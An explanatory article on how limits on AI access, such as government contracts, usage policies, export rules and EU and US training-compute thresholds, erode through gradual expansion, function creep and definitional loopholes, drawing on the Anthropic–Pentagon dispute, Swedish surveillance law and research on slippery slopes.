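# Limits on AI access and how they erode step by step

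## What a limit on AI access consists of

Governments, AI companies and their customers restrict who may use an AI system, how much computing power anyone may gather to build one, and what people may do with it. These restrictions appear in statutes, export rules, contracts and company terms of service. Many are weak because they were drafted around what the restricted party was doing at the time but permit it to do much more. The party can then expand its activities in small steps, beyond what the drafters had in mind, without breaking the restriction.

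In a hypothetical case, a government agency buys access to a language model, a program that reads and produces text, to translate foreign-language documents. The contract permits any use in "support of the agency's mission". In the first year, staff translate letters, court papers and identity documents. Few officers have time to read full translations, so in the second year they ask the model for summaries. Officers can't keep up with the summaries either, so a manager has the model rank the people named in them, and officers open the most urgent files first. By the fourth year, the model also recommends whether to detain each person at the top of the list. The agency never amends the contract and doesn't need to, because detaining people is also part of its mission.

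### The parts of a limit

A limit on AI access must specify whom it binds, what it restricts, the reference point for measuring conduct, who may amend it, and who can see whether the bound party complies. The agency's contract clearly identifies the parties but is vague about nearly everything else.

The parties to a limit also need to be defined carefully. The contract binds the agency and the seller, but it may not bind a second agency that receives the ranked list. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dealt with a similar gap when it sold its models to the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The company reported in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that the department's intelligence agencies would not use its services, and that serving them would require a new agreement. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, distinguishes the provider,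 which develops a system or has one developed and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority (*Article 3*, European Commission text). In the invented case, the seller is the provider and the agency is the deployer.

What a limit restricts may be computing power, place, users or purpose.

Limits on computing power often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one calculation on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Computing capacity is instead measured as a speed, often in petaflops, each of which is 10^15 operations a second.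 The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls on commercial technology, defines a supercomputer as a system with a capacity of at least 100 petaflops at double precision, or 200 at single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. A machine at the double-precision threshold would need a little over three years at full capacity to perform 10^25 operations. A cap on the capacity that a party may hold or rent is a compute perimeter.

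Limits on where AI can be accessed usually work through an export licence. The University of Arkansas at Little Rock's glossary describes this licence as the document by which an agency authorises an export or related activity "as specified on the application".

Whether a developer can limit who uses a model depends on how users access it. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define a model's weights as parameters that training adjusts repeatedly and that largely determine the model's output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that publishing them lets others modify and adapt it. A developer can instead keep the model on its own computers and offer access through an application programming interface (API), which carries customers' requests to the model. According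 to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), a developer that provides access through an API controls the interaction and can add safeguards, but loses that control once it releases the weights. After the weights are public, a list of approved users does little to limit who can run the model.

Purpose is the hardest of these to define. Developers restrict it through a usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses and binds customers through the terms of service or the model's licence. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) counted 127 distinct restrictions in the policies of 30 developers. As of April 2024, only seven of the 30 named weapons and only seven named surveillance. The AI Act uses the term "intended purpose" for the use that the provider says it designed the system for in the instructions,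 sales material and technical documents.

A purpose can be so broad that it restricts nothing. European data-protection regulators faced this problem long before language models. DMA's *EU watchdog turns its attention to privacy policies and data notices* reported that their joint body, the Article 29 Working Party, rejected phrases such as "improving users' experience" as too vague to state a purpose. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Clarifies Purpose Limitation Principle* describes a further requirement that any later use of personal data be compatible with the purpose for which the organisation collected it. "Support of the agency's mission" would have trouble meeting the requirement for a specific purpose, and it provides no original purpose to compare a later use with.

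Who may amend a limit, and how freely, varies greatly between kinds of limit. The holder of a US export licence may make only non-material changes to it, and Bureau of Industry and Security rules treat any other unauthorised change as a violation. The European Commission must amend the 10^25 figure, which *Recital 111* calls an "initial threshold", when that is necessary to keep up with the state of the art. Usage policies are the easiest to change, since, as Klyman puts it, "developers alone decide what constitutes acceptable use". Amending the agency's contract requires both signatures, but its key terms refer to the agency's mission, which the director can restate in a memo without amending the contract.

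A limit also depends on who can see how the model is used. If the agency reaches the model through an API, the seller could in principle notice that the requests have changed from letters in Arabic to lists of names, but it can't see the requests if the agency runs a copy on its own servers. OpenAI relies on this difference in its military contract. It serves the models only from the cloud and runs classifiers, programs that sort requests and outputs, and it believes this will let it verify compliance independently. Outsiders see much less in either arrangement, and Klyman found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies.

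### Current use and claimed scope

A limit set by current use restricts a party based on the models, users or tasks it has now. Claimed scope is everything the party asserts a right to do, including what it does not yet do. A limit on claimed scope narrows that claimed right.

Suppose the seller asks in the first year whether the agency will use the model to pick people for detention. The agency's lawyer replies that it only translates documents and has no plans to do anything else. The reply may be honest, but it describes that year's uses, and the contract still covers every use that supports the mission. A court might consult such a letter to interpret an ambiguous clause, but this clause is broad more than ambiguous. A practical test is to ask what would have to happen before the new use could begin. With only the assurance, the agency would have to change its mind, while a limit on claimed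 scope would require it to come back to the seller for a new agreement.

The Pentagon gave an assurance of this form in February 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that the department was pressing four AI companies to permit "all lawful purposes", and that Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In a statement carried in the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways* (2026), Sean Parnell responded for the Pentagon that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and that it did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He also asked in that statement for use "for all lawful purposes". The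 two positions are consistent, because the department could ask to be free to do things it did not want to do.

The department had reasons to claim more access than it used. Emil Michael, its undersecretary for research, feared that the military would grow used to a model and then be "prevented from using it" in an emergency, CBS News' *What's behind the Anthropic-Pentagon feud* (2026) reported. The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026) reported that an official also called it impractical to negotiate individual use cases. These objections are fair, since no military can list its future needs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the two exceptions had not slowed the armed forces' use of Claude "to date", as quoted in Gold's *Anthropic rejects latest Pentagon offer* (2026). His reply does not address Michael's worry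 about a future emergency. The Pentagon later barred Anthropic from military contracts, and the company lost its challenge in September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

A party can turn an assurance into a limit by writing it into the contract. OpenAI first reported that the department "was not planning" mass domestic surveillance. In March 2026 the company announced new contract language stating that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". This clause covers future as well as present uses. Its scope is less certain because it opens with "Consistent with applicable laws" and covers only intentional use.

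### Fixed and moving reference points

A limit's reference point can be fixed, such as a dated text or a number, or it can be whatever is current when someone applies the limit. The AI Act uses both kinds for the same group of models. The 10^25 figure stays the same until the Commission changes it. The Act also defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of "the most advanced" general-purpose models, so that standard rises as the leading models improve. On a literal reading, an unchanged model could meet the standard one year and fall short of it two years later.

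Either kind of reference point can go with either kind of limit, which gives four combinations.

| | Fixed reference point | Moving reference point |
|---|---|---|
| **Limit set by current use** | A US export licence, tied to the transaction on the application | "High-impact capabilities" in the AI Act, tied to the leading models of the day |
| **Limit on claimed scope** | The two exclusions that Anthropic sought, which name the forbidden uses | "All lawful purposes" in OpenAI's contract, tied to the law in force |

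If the agency had bought its model on the terms of an export licence, with translation as the activity on the application, it would have had to ask again before using the model for summaries. That is strict, and it requires paperwork for a change that probably harms no one. A clause that permitted "the unit's usual tasks" would be far weaker, because its reference point is current use, which changes. Once summaries are usual, a manager would compare ranking with summarising and no longer with translation.

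Anthropic and OpenAI differed on the lower row of the table. According to Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (2026), Anthropic wanted explicit bans that would apply even to uses the government argued were legal, while OpenAI's general permission follows existing law and Pentagon policy. Such a permission can narrow if legislators tighten the law, but it can also widen, and a government customer may help widen it. An explicit ban avoids this problem only if nothing else in the contract overrides it. Gold reports Anthropic's complaint that the Pentagon's compromise offer included wording that would let the safeguards be "disregarded at will".

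It is not always clear which kind of reference point a text contains. OpenAI says its contract holds the department to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", even if those rules later change. The contract cites a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026), an analysis on the website of the research company Answer.AI, acknowledges the citation but denies that it has the effect OpenAI describes. The published wording gives this view considerable support. The date appears in a sentence about testing systems before deployment, while the ban on directing weapons applies "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", a phrase with no date. If the department dropped its own requirement and no other law or regulation imposed one, the ban would no longer apply to anything.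 OpenAI also relies on its cloud-only deployment, which does not depend on the directive, to keep its models out of autonomous weapons.

### Breach, circumvention and erosion

An open breach is conduct that the wording of a limit forbids. If the contract ruled out detention recommendations and the agency produced them anyway, the seller could prove a breach by comparing the recommendations with the clause. Under the wording "support of the agency's mission", the seller cannot prove a breach at any of the four stages.

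Circumvention means keeping to the wording of a limit while defeating its purpose. Suppose again that the contract forbids the model to recommend detention. The agency has the model score each person from 0 to 100 instead, and a spreadsheet marks everyone above 80 for arrest. The AI Act's rules on biometric identification, the recognition of people by their faces or other bodily features, cover a similar tactic. A police force might try to escape the rules on "real-time" systems by briefly delaying each match. Article 3 therefore counts systems with "limited short delays" as real-time, explicitly to avoid circumvention.

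Erosion is a series of small changes that together defeat a limit's purpose without any open decision to abandon it. It can happen without deception, and often without bad faith. The officer who first asked for a summary wanted to get through a stack of files, and the manager who asked for a ranking wanted to see the urgent ones first. Scholars of surveillance and technology call one common form function creep, the gradual spread of a system to purposes other than those it was introduced for. An investigator can find a breach by checking one act against one clause, but finding erosion requires comparing current practice with the original. An agency that has only ever said its system "supported its mission" may not have a record of the original practice to compare against.

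Use can grow without eroding the limit. A legislature that debates a wider use and votes for it, for example, has openly amended the limit. What counts as erosion also depends on the limit's purpose. If the purpose was to keep the model away from decisions about people's liberty, the summaries may be harmless, and the trouble starts with the ranking. If it was to confine the model to language work, even the ranking might pass as a kind of sorting, and the recommendations would be the first clear departure. The agency's contract doesn't state a purpose for the limit, so the seller and the agency could disagree in good faith about when, or whether, anything went wrong.

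## How small steps move a limit

### The moving baseline

A contract might let a customer expand its use of a model by up to 10% of the present level at a time. A customer that starts at 1,000 requests a day may expand to 1,100. That figure becomes the present level, so the next expansion may reach 1,210. After n expansions, the permitted level is the starting level multiplied by 1.1^n. A customer that complies with the contract at every step can therefore reach 2.14 times its starting level after 8 expansions and 10.8 times after 25.

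If the contract measures use against a fixed start, the customer can never exceed 1.1 times the original level, however many steps it takes. This requires cumulative counting, which means adding the steps together before comparing the total with the limit. Fixing the size of each step isn't enough. If each step may add 10% of the original level and nobody adds up the steps, the customer gains 100 requests at a time and reaches 3.5 times the original level after 25 steps.

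| Steps taken | Each step up to 10% of the present level | Each step up to 10% of the starting level | All steps together up to 10% of the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times the start | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 8 | 2.14 times | 1.8 times | 1.1 times |
| 25 | 10.8 times | 3.5 times | 1.1 times |

Lowering the percentage only slows the growth. Use doubles after 8 steps at 10%, 15 steps at 5%, and 70 steps at 1%. How often the reference point moves also matters. If a customer's use may grow 10% each quarter over the previous one, it can reach 2.14 times its starting level in two years. If the contract compares each quarter with the level at the beginning of the year, use can reach only 1.21 times its starting level.

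A fixed start forces a customer whose workload doubles for innocent reasons to reopen the contract. It also requires a way to measure change. A regulator can add up the computing power a developer uses in successive modifications to a model, but no unit measures how far summarizing goes beyond translating. For the agency that bought a translation model, the fixed start would therefore have to be a written description of the original task.

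### The objector's problem

Suppose an expansion comes in 20 steps. Each step does an affected party 1 unit of harm, and objecting would do her 5, perhaps through legal fees or a damaged business relationship. If she judges each step alone, she never objects, because 5 is more than 1, and the 20 steps do her 20 units of harm. An objection at the first step that ended the whole series would have done her only 5.

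She notices every step and values each one correctly. But she compares what she would lose by objecting with the loss from one step, when she should compare it with all the losses an objection would prevent. Those losses total 20 at the first step and 6 at step 15, when objecting is still just worthwhile. From step 16 onward she gains nothing by objecting, so if she has stayed silent until then, she has good reason to stay silent for the remaining steps.

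If the objection has only a probability p of ending the series, objecting at the first step is worthwhile only when 20p exceeds 5, so p must be above one in four. If each objection stops only the step at hand, she would have to give up 100 to block all 20. The problem is worse when many people share the harm. Ten people who split the loss equally would each lose 2 over the whole series, so none of them alone has reason to give up 5, although the group would be better off by 15 if one of them did.

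### Salami tactics and conspicuous lines

A party that understands the objector's problem can exploit it. The economist Thomas Schelling described how in *Arms and Influence* (1966), a book on threats and bargaining between states. A party using salami tactics takes what it wants in slices too thin to provoke a response. Schelling's example is a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades in deeper. At each stage, the parents must decide whether he has disobeyed, and before long they are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Schelling thought a state could wear down another's commitment to retaliate in the same way, by starting with an intrusion too small to justify retaliation and gradually enlarging it.

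The tactic works best against a party whose only possible response is drastic. A seller that can only cancel the agency's contract will not cancel it over summaries. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling suggested dividing the threat as well, into penalties small enough that the threatening party is willing to impose them for early transgressions. Carrying out the first few makes the rest credible. In the example with 20 steps, someone who would lose only 0.5 by objecting would have reason to object to a step that made her lose 1. A seller could get a similar effect from a right to demand a written explanation or to suspend one feature.

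A conspicuous line is another defence. Schelling pointed to poison gas, which the main powers refrained from using on the battlefield in the Second World War. Both sides could understand "no gas" without negotiating, whereas "some gas" would have left them to settle how much, where and against whom. Even a small crossing of such a line clearly counts, and after it there may be no equally obvious place to stop. The objector can therefore treat a small first crossing as the start of the whole series and compare her 5 with 20.

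"Translation only" would have given the agency a clear limit, while people could have argued at every stage over what counted as "language tasks of limited sensitivity." But clear limits are often drawn in the wrong place. "Translation only" forbids harmless summaries and allows officers to use translations in harmful ways.

### Function creep

The limit moved even though nobody at the agency was deliberately moving it in small steps. Koops (2021) observed in *The concept of function creep* that hundreds of publications a year use the term "function creep" to criticise changes like this, yet none had analysed the concept. He defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity".

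The "proper activity" of a system is what the system is for, so anyone applying the definition needs a view of its purpose as well as a record of its use. A "transformative" change is a change of kind. It is "imperceptible" when it looks like more of the same, and "contestable" because people could reasonably disagree about it if they noticed it.

Ordinary innovation lacks at least one of these features. If the agency adds Turkish to the languages it translates, it does more of the same work. If it announces a tool for recommending detention and invites debate, it makes a transformative change openly. The ranking fits Koops's definition much better, because officers treated it as a way to sort summaries even though it determined whose file anyone would read. Koops also notes that the term is pejorative. Someone who calls a change "function creep" asserts that it needs a debate, but still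 has to show that it was bad.

In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Arif Kornweitz objects to treating such changes as exceptions. He argues that developers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed and that function creep is their "modus operandi". For example, an employer can turn a system that controls entry to its grounds into one that records attendance. He thinks talk of creep wrongly suggests that designers control how people use a system, and hides the question of who decided its proper purpose.

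The factual part of this objection is hard to dispute, especially for language models. A model that translates can usually summarise and rank as well, without any technical change. But repurposing isn't harmless just because it is normal. If anything, its being normal strengthens the case for limiting claimed scope, because a restriction that only describes today's use will routinely go out of date.

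One of Kornweitz's own cases supports the same point. The World Food Programme, the United Nations' food-aid agency, keeps a database with biometric data on aid recipients in conflict areas. When it announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data-analysis company with ties to intelligence agencies, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would punish them for supposedly supplying data to the United States. The programme said Palantir had no access to the database. The database's function had not changed, but the workers were in danger because others might suspect a new use. Koops's definition does not cover this case because it requires a change in activity.

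Kornweitz's example of beneficial creep is less convincing. Researchers repurposed a medical risk-scoring system to show that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients, because it used past spending to estimate need. Koops defines function creep as imperceptible, and this repurposing hardly was, since the researchers described it in a journal.

### Why one step leads to another

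A series of steps is a slippery slope only if taking one step makes the next more likely. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh explains how this can happen and stresses that there are many different mechanisms. Three of them apply readily to limits on AI access.

The simplest way a small step can move a limit is by lowering the cost of the next step. Volokh's *Slippery Slope June* starts from the claim that gun registration might lead to confiscation. A register tells officials who owns guns, which makes confiscation cheaper for a later legislature, whatever the supporters of registration intended. The agency paid for security approvals, staff training and a connection to the model in the first year, so by the third year a manager who wanted rankings only had to type a new instruction. Volokh's *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk* recommends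 that decision-makers consider how a proposed action would change the cost of later ones.

A step can also change attitudes. In *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, Volokh describes an "is-ought heuristic": people infer from a rule's existence that the reasons behind it are probably sound. This makes them more willing to accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons. An officer who joins the agency in its third year finds the ranking in daily use and assumes that someone checked it. Because the ranking was meant to save officers' time, the new officer may also accept a recommendation, which saves more.

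People can also miss small changes, because they have limited attention and keep it for changes that look large. The objector, by contrast, sees each step clearly and decides not to act. Making it easier to object would help her, but not someone who never noticed the changes. That person needs a report that adds up the changes since the beginning.

### Experiments on gradual misconduct

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) appeared to show in the laboratory that observers tolerate gradual misconduct more than sudden misconduct. A later attempt to replicate it failed and one of its two authors has disowned its claims, so the paper is weak support for claims about erosion.

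In the main task, participants looked at photographs of a jar holding about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the amount. They approved an estimate by signing a statement that they believed it was accurate to within 10%, and they earned 4% of every estimate they approved. A computer checked one decision in ten at random and fined them $5 if they had approved an estimate outside the 10% range. Approving an estimate of $14 therefore earned about six cents on average, which gave participants a small conflict of interest, like that of auditors whose clients pay them.

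The experimenters supplied the estimates for 16 rounds. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to about $14. The other group saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached the same $14. The gradual estimates passed the 10% limit in the fourth round, when the jar held $10.01 and the estimate was $11.21. A participant who compared each estimate only with the previous one would have seen a rise of 3% or 4%.

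Both groups saw the same estimates from round 11 onward. In the first study, which had 76 participants, the gradual group approved 52% of these estimates and the abrupt group approved 24%. In round 11, just after the jump, 26% of the gradual group approved the estimate, compared with 3% of the abrupt group. By round 16, approval had risen to 61% in the gradual group and 37% in the abrupt group. Many people in the abrupt group therefore also came to accept the inflated estimates after seeing several.

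Three further studies tested explanations for the gap:

- In the second study (74 participants), people made their own estimates after 12 rounds of approving, and the experimenters paid them for accuracy. The gradual group guessed $11.14 on average and the abrupt group $10.23, which suggests that the rising estimates had partly changed what people believed was in the jar.
- The third (148 participants) paid some people a fixed fee, so that they earned nothing extra by approving. Approval fell, but a gap remained, at 31% against 16%.
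- The fourth (65 participants) paid people $1 for each correct judgement. The gradual group still approved 19% of the inflated estimates, and the abrupt group 3%.

These results are now in serious doubt. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators report on the data behind their joint papers, Max Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, that it did not confirm the original results, and that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". The site also records that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that her co-author has never had the raw data.

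The paper is connected to a wider dispute over Gino's work. In 2023 Harvard asked for four of her articles to be retracted over concerns about data tampering, according to Bazerman, Minson and colleagues in *About 'Many Co-Authors'*. GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025) reported that the university had ended her employment. She denies any misconduct, as she told Byrne in *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence* (2025). When he explains why he abandoned the 2009 paper, Bazerman cites the failed replication and does not allege that anyone tampered with its data.

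A separate experiment found that people cheated about twice as much when opportunities to cheat grew gradually, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*. The abstract of *The Slippery Slope* (2015) attributes such slides to moral disengagement, in which people stop applying their own moral standards to what they do. Because this work concerns people's own cheating, it can't replace the lost evidence about people observing someone else.

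Even a successful replication would have been weak evidence about institutions. Each participant worked alone for a single session, with no files to consult and no colleagues to ask. An agency has records, lawyers and outside critics, any of which might help it notice gradual change. It also has staff turnover, and budgets and careers that depend on a programme's growth, which might make it slower to notice or less willing to act. The moving-baseline arithmetic and the objector's problem do not depend on these experiments, because neither assumes that people misperceive small changes.

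### Swedish surveillance law

For institutions, the record of how a real limit changed is a better source. *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi, describes one such change, based on his study of Swedish legislative papers from 1945 to 2013. In the early 1970s, Sweden permitted preventive surveillance of suspected members of terrorist organisations whom it could not deport because they would be in danger abroad. The surveillance included phone tapping under a court order. Legislators considered these measures a serious departure from normal legal safeguards and accepted them only because they applied to so few people, usually no more than three a year. In 1988, a parliamentary committee considered extending the measures to Swedish citizens and declared further exceptions "out of the question".

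In 2007, after the attacks in the United States, Madrid and London, a law gave the Security Service a wider mandate for preventive surveillance against terrorism and other security crimes. The government argued that this was no great departure, because the law on deportable foreigners already allowed such measures. A 2012 law then let law-enforcement agencies obtain communications metadata, such as the past locations of phones, on their own authority. They could do so if the information could be particularly important in preventing or detecting crimes that carry two years or more in prison.

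Naarttijärvi also describes "safeguard rollbacks", in which the purpose of a power stays the same while its protections weaken. When Sweden's signals-intelligence agency gained access to international cables in 2008, the police and the Security Service could not direct its collection. They gained that right in 2013, on condition that they received no intelligence about matters under criminal investigation. The government later found this condition impractical and in 2019 replaced it with a ban on using the material in investigations. In a 2002 draft of his article, Volokh calls a similar pattern the "enforcement need" slope, in which people accept a measure, find that it works poorly without stronger powers, and then grant those powers.

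This record is much closer to AI access limits than pennies in a jar, but it can't show what caused the changes. Sweden might have passed the 2007 law after the attacks even without the 1970s law. The record does show that officials used an exception as a precedent after the people who made the exception had warned against extending it.

### When small steps are sound

Widening access in steps can be the most careful way to do it. Drug companies test a new medicine on a small group before giving it to thousands, and few people would call that erosion. The agency could sensibly have tried summaries in one office, compared them with full translations and expanded their use only if errors were rare. A rule against every step beyond the original use would have forced it to choose between a large untested change and none.

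Arguments that a first step will lead to disaster are also often weak. Suppose someone predicts a chain of 20 steps, each 90% likely once the previous one has happened. The chance that all 20 happen is 0.9^20, or about 12%. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, a law article on slippery slopes, makes a better, more modest argument that one step makes a later one more likely, without making it inevitable or even highly likely. Volokh likewise rejects the views that a slippery-slope argument settles an issue and that it is simply a fallacy.

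How much the added likelihood matters depends on the stakes. If a pilot project would bring 3 units of benefit and the feared outcome would do 10 units of harm, the fear justifies rejecting the pilot only if it raises the probability of that outcome by more than 30 percentage points. People who overestimate the risk will block good projects. Volokh's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* calls this loss the "slippery slope inefficiency". A firm limit on the feared outcome can reduce the loss, and Volokh discusses using constitutions for this purpose. An agency that had bound itself never to use the model for detention decisions could have tried using it for summaries with less opposition.

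### Telling revision from erosion

Learning and erosion both proceed by small steps, so the size of a step can't distinguish them. It is more useful to ask whether the party that made the change announced it, judged it against the limit's original purpose, had new evidence to support it, and can still reverse it.

An announcement must reach people who could object, such as the seller and the agency's inspector. A memo to the officers who asked for the ranking would not count.

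The comparison with the original purpose is the most important of the four tests, because expansions measured against a moving baseline can pass the other three. The customer in the first example could announce every 10% expansion, support it with a study and keep the option of reversing it, and still double its use in eight steps. Koops, whom Kornweitz quotes, proposes a similar remedy. He says organisations should regularly assess their systems and, where a function has crept, argue why the change fits what the system is supposed to do. That requires someone to have written the purpose down and someone to decide whose account of it counts. Kornweitz's objection is strongest on the second requirement.

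Evidence for loosening a limit has to bear on the new use. If the agency checked 500 summaries against full translations and found few serious errors, it would have grounds for using summaries but no evidence about ranking people. Showing that a limit is inconvenient isn't enough either, because a useful limit has to prevent something.

Whether a step can be reversed depends on practice as much as on law. The agency may have the right to stop ranking files, but stopping will be hard if it has reassigned the officers who used to read them. It could keep some of those officers in place during a trial and set a date on which the ranking ends unless someone renews it.

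These four questions test only the procedure, so a party may answer them all well and still be wrong about the new use, and a step that fails one may still be a good idea.

The Swedish laws do well on the criterion of announcement, because the government proposed them openly, but less well on the criterion of purpose. In 2007, the government compared its proposal with the earlier exception but did not address the reasons that had confined the exception to a few people, so the law was not an open decision to abandon the principle that the 1988 committee had defended. The evidence was also doubtful. In 2015, Sweden lowered the threshold for placing a person under preventive surveillance after an evaluation found the old one difficult to meet, but that finding showed that the safeguard was restricting surveillance as intended. Sweden tightened one limit in 2019, when it moved the power to authorise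 metadata collection from the law-enforcement agencies to prosecutors, but only after the European Union's highest court had required approval by a court or an independent authority.

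## Training-compute thresholds

A developer with good records can count the operations it used to train a model, so legislators can keep small steps from eroding a limit on training compute by applying the limit to the total across all steps. Whether a law does this depends on how it defines the total, especially whose operations it includes when several companies train the same model in turn.

### Why laws count operations

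A training-compute threshold sets the amount of training compute at which a developer takes on extra duties, but it doesn't prohibit training above that amount. Under the EU AI Act, these duties include evaluating the model, reducing serious risks, reporting incidents and keeping the model secure. Nobody can test a model for dangerous capabilities before it is trained, so the duties are tied to compute, even though capabilities would be a more exact basis.

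*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, sets out the case for counting operations instead. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, a pattern researchers describe with formulas called scaling laws. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud companies could check it without seeing trade secrets. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold mostly affects developers that can afford the duties.

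The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give 6 × P × D as the approximate training compute for many language models, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers may instead multiply the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second each, running at half that speed, would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over 23 days. Either estimate needs to be accurate only to within 30%.

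### The thresholds in force

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Amendments to the Act in July 2026 mainly postponed the rules on high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* says they did not defer the duties on general-purpose models, and the European Commission's consolidated text still has the 10^25 threshold. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

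California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure but takes effect on 1 January 2027. Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, required developers to report on models above 10^26 operations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

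### Four gaps in the definitions

A developer can make a model more capable without a matching increase in the training compute that counts toward a legal threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined four ways of doing this and proposed a correction for each. They compared the AI Act with Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

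| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A detectable general improvement at about 14.4% of the original training compute | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15%, in one round or several together |
| Reuse of an existing model | Up to about 10 times less compute | Lower the threshold tenfold, to 10^24 in the EU, or cover every model taught by one above the threshold |
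| Model expansion | 20% to 76% less compute | Lower the EU threshold to 5 × 10^24, or to 2 × 10^24 for caution |
| More computing per request | 100 to 1,000 times more per request replaces about 100 times more training | Add the equivalent training compute to the total |

Executive Order 14110 left a gap by not saying whether to add fine-tuning compute to the compute used in the original training. A developer could have trained a model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations, fine-tuned it with another 0.2 × 10^26, and argued that neither run exceeded the 10^26 threshold. SB 1047 would have counted large fine-tuning runs only if the starting model was already above the threshold. The AI Act is clearer, because it counts "cumulative" computation and recital 111 names fine-tuning.

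Pistillo and Villalobos don't want to count all fine-tuning, since it typically uses less than 1% of the original compute and one public repository held more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. They derive their 15% figure from test loss, a model's average error in predicting text it hasn't seen. Because test loss varies by about 1% by chance, they treat a fall of 2% as the smallest reliable improvement. Under a scaling law, achieving that takes 0.98^(-1/0.15), or 1.144, times the original compute, which is about 15% more. The figure describes general improvement and may be far too high for particular tasks, since the paper cites a case in which fine-tuning with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute drastically improved performance.

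The main form of reuse is distillation, in which a new "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The estimate of a tenfold saving rests on very different cases. Developers distilled one language model, MiniMA, with 50 times less compute, while the best distilled models in another comparison matched ordinary ones with 60% less, a 2.5-fold saving. Several of the other figures give the student's size rather than the compute used to train it.

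A developer could also train a teacher above the threshold, keep it private and sell only the student. The Commission's guidelines leave much of this gap open because they exclude the compute used to train the teacher. They do count the compute used to generate private training data, even for samples the developer throws away. Suppose training the teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, generating its outputs took 0.1 × 10^25, and training the student took 0.5 × 10^25. The student's total is 0.6 × 10^25, so the presumption doesn't apply to it. The teacher might still be covered, because the guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if its provider uses it for internal processes essential to a product. Whether teaching a student is such a process is debatable.

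Model expansion adds parameters to a trained model and trains it further. The enlarged model learns faster than one of the same size trained from scratch. The EU guidelines count the compute behind any reused weights, so developers can't leave out the first run. But the two runs together can still take less compute than training an equally capable model from scratch. The highest estimated saving, 76%, comes from an image model, and the same method saved only 39% on BERT, an early language model. These models were tiny compared with those the laws cover, so the savings could be quite different near 10^25 FLOP.

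Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference. A developer can use more compute at this stage by having the model reason for longer, or produce many answers and pick the best. The training thresholds don't count this compute, and Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the EU, US and UK regimes don't address it. Under Pistillo and Villalobos's proposed correction, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would count as a 10^26 FLOP model if it used 1,000 times the inference compute normal for its size. But developers and customers can choose how much compute to use on each request, so the same model could be above the threshold in one product and below it in another. Heavy inference is expensive to offer to many users, which may limit how often developers use it to avoid a threshold.

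Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure these savings. The estimates are good enough to show that the gaps exist, but too rough to write into law. A law based on them would lower the threshold tenfold even for a developer that had only halved its compute through distillation.

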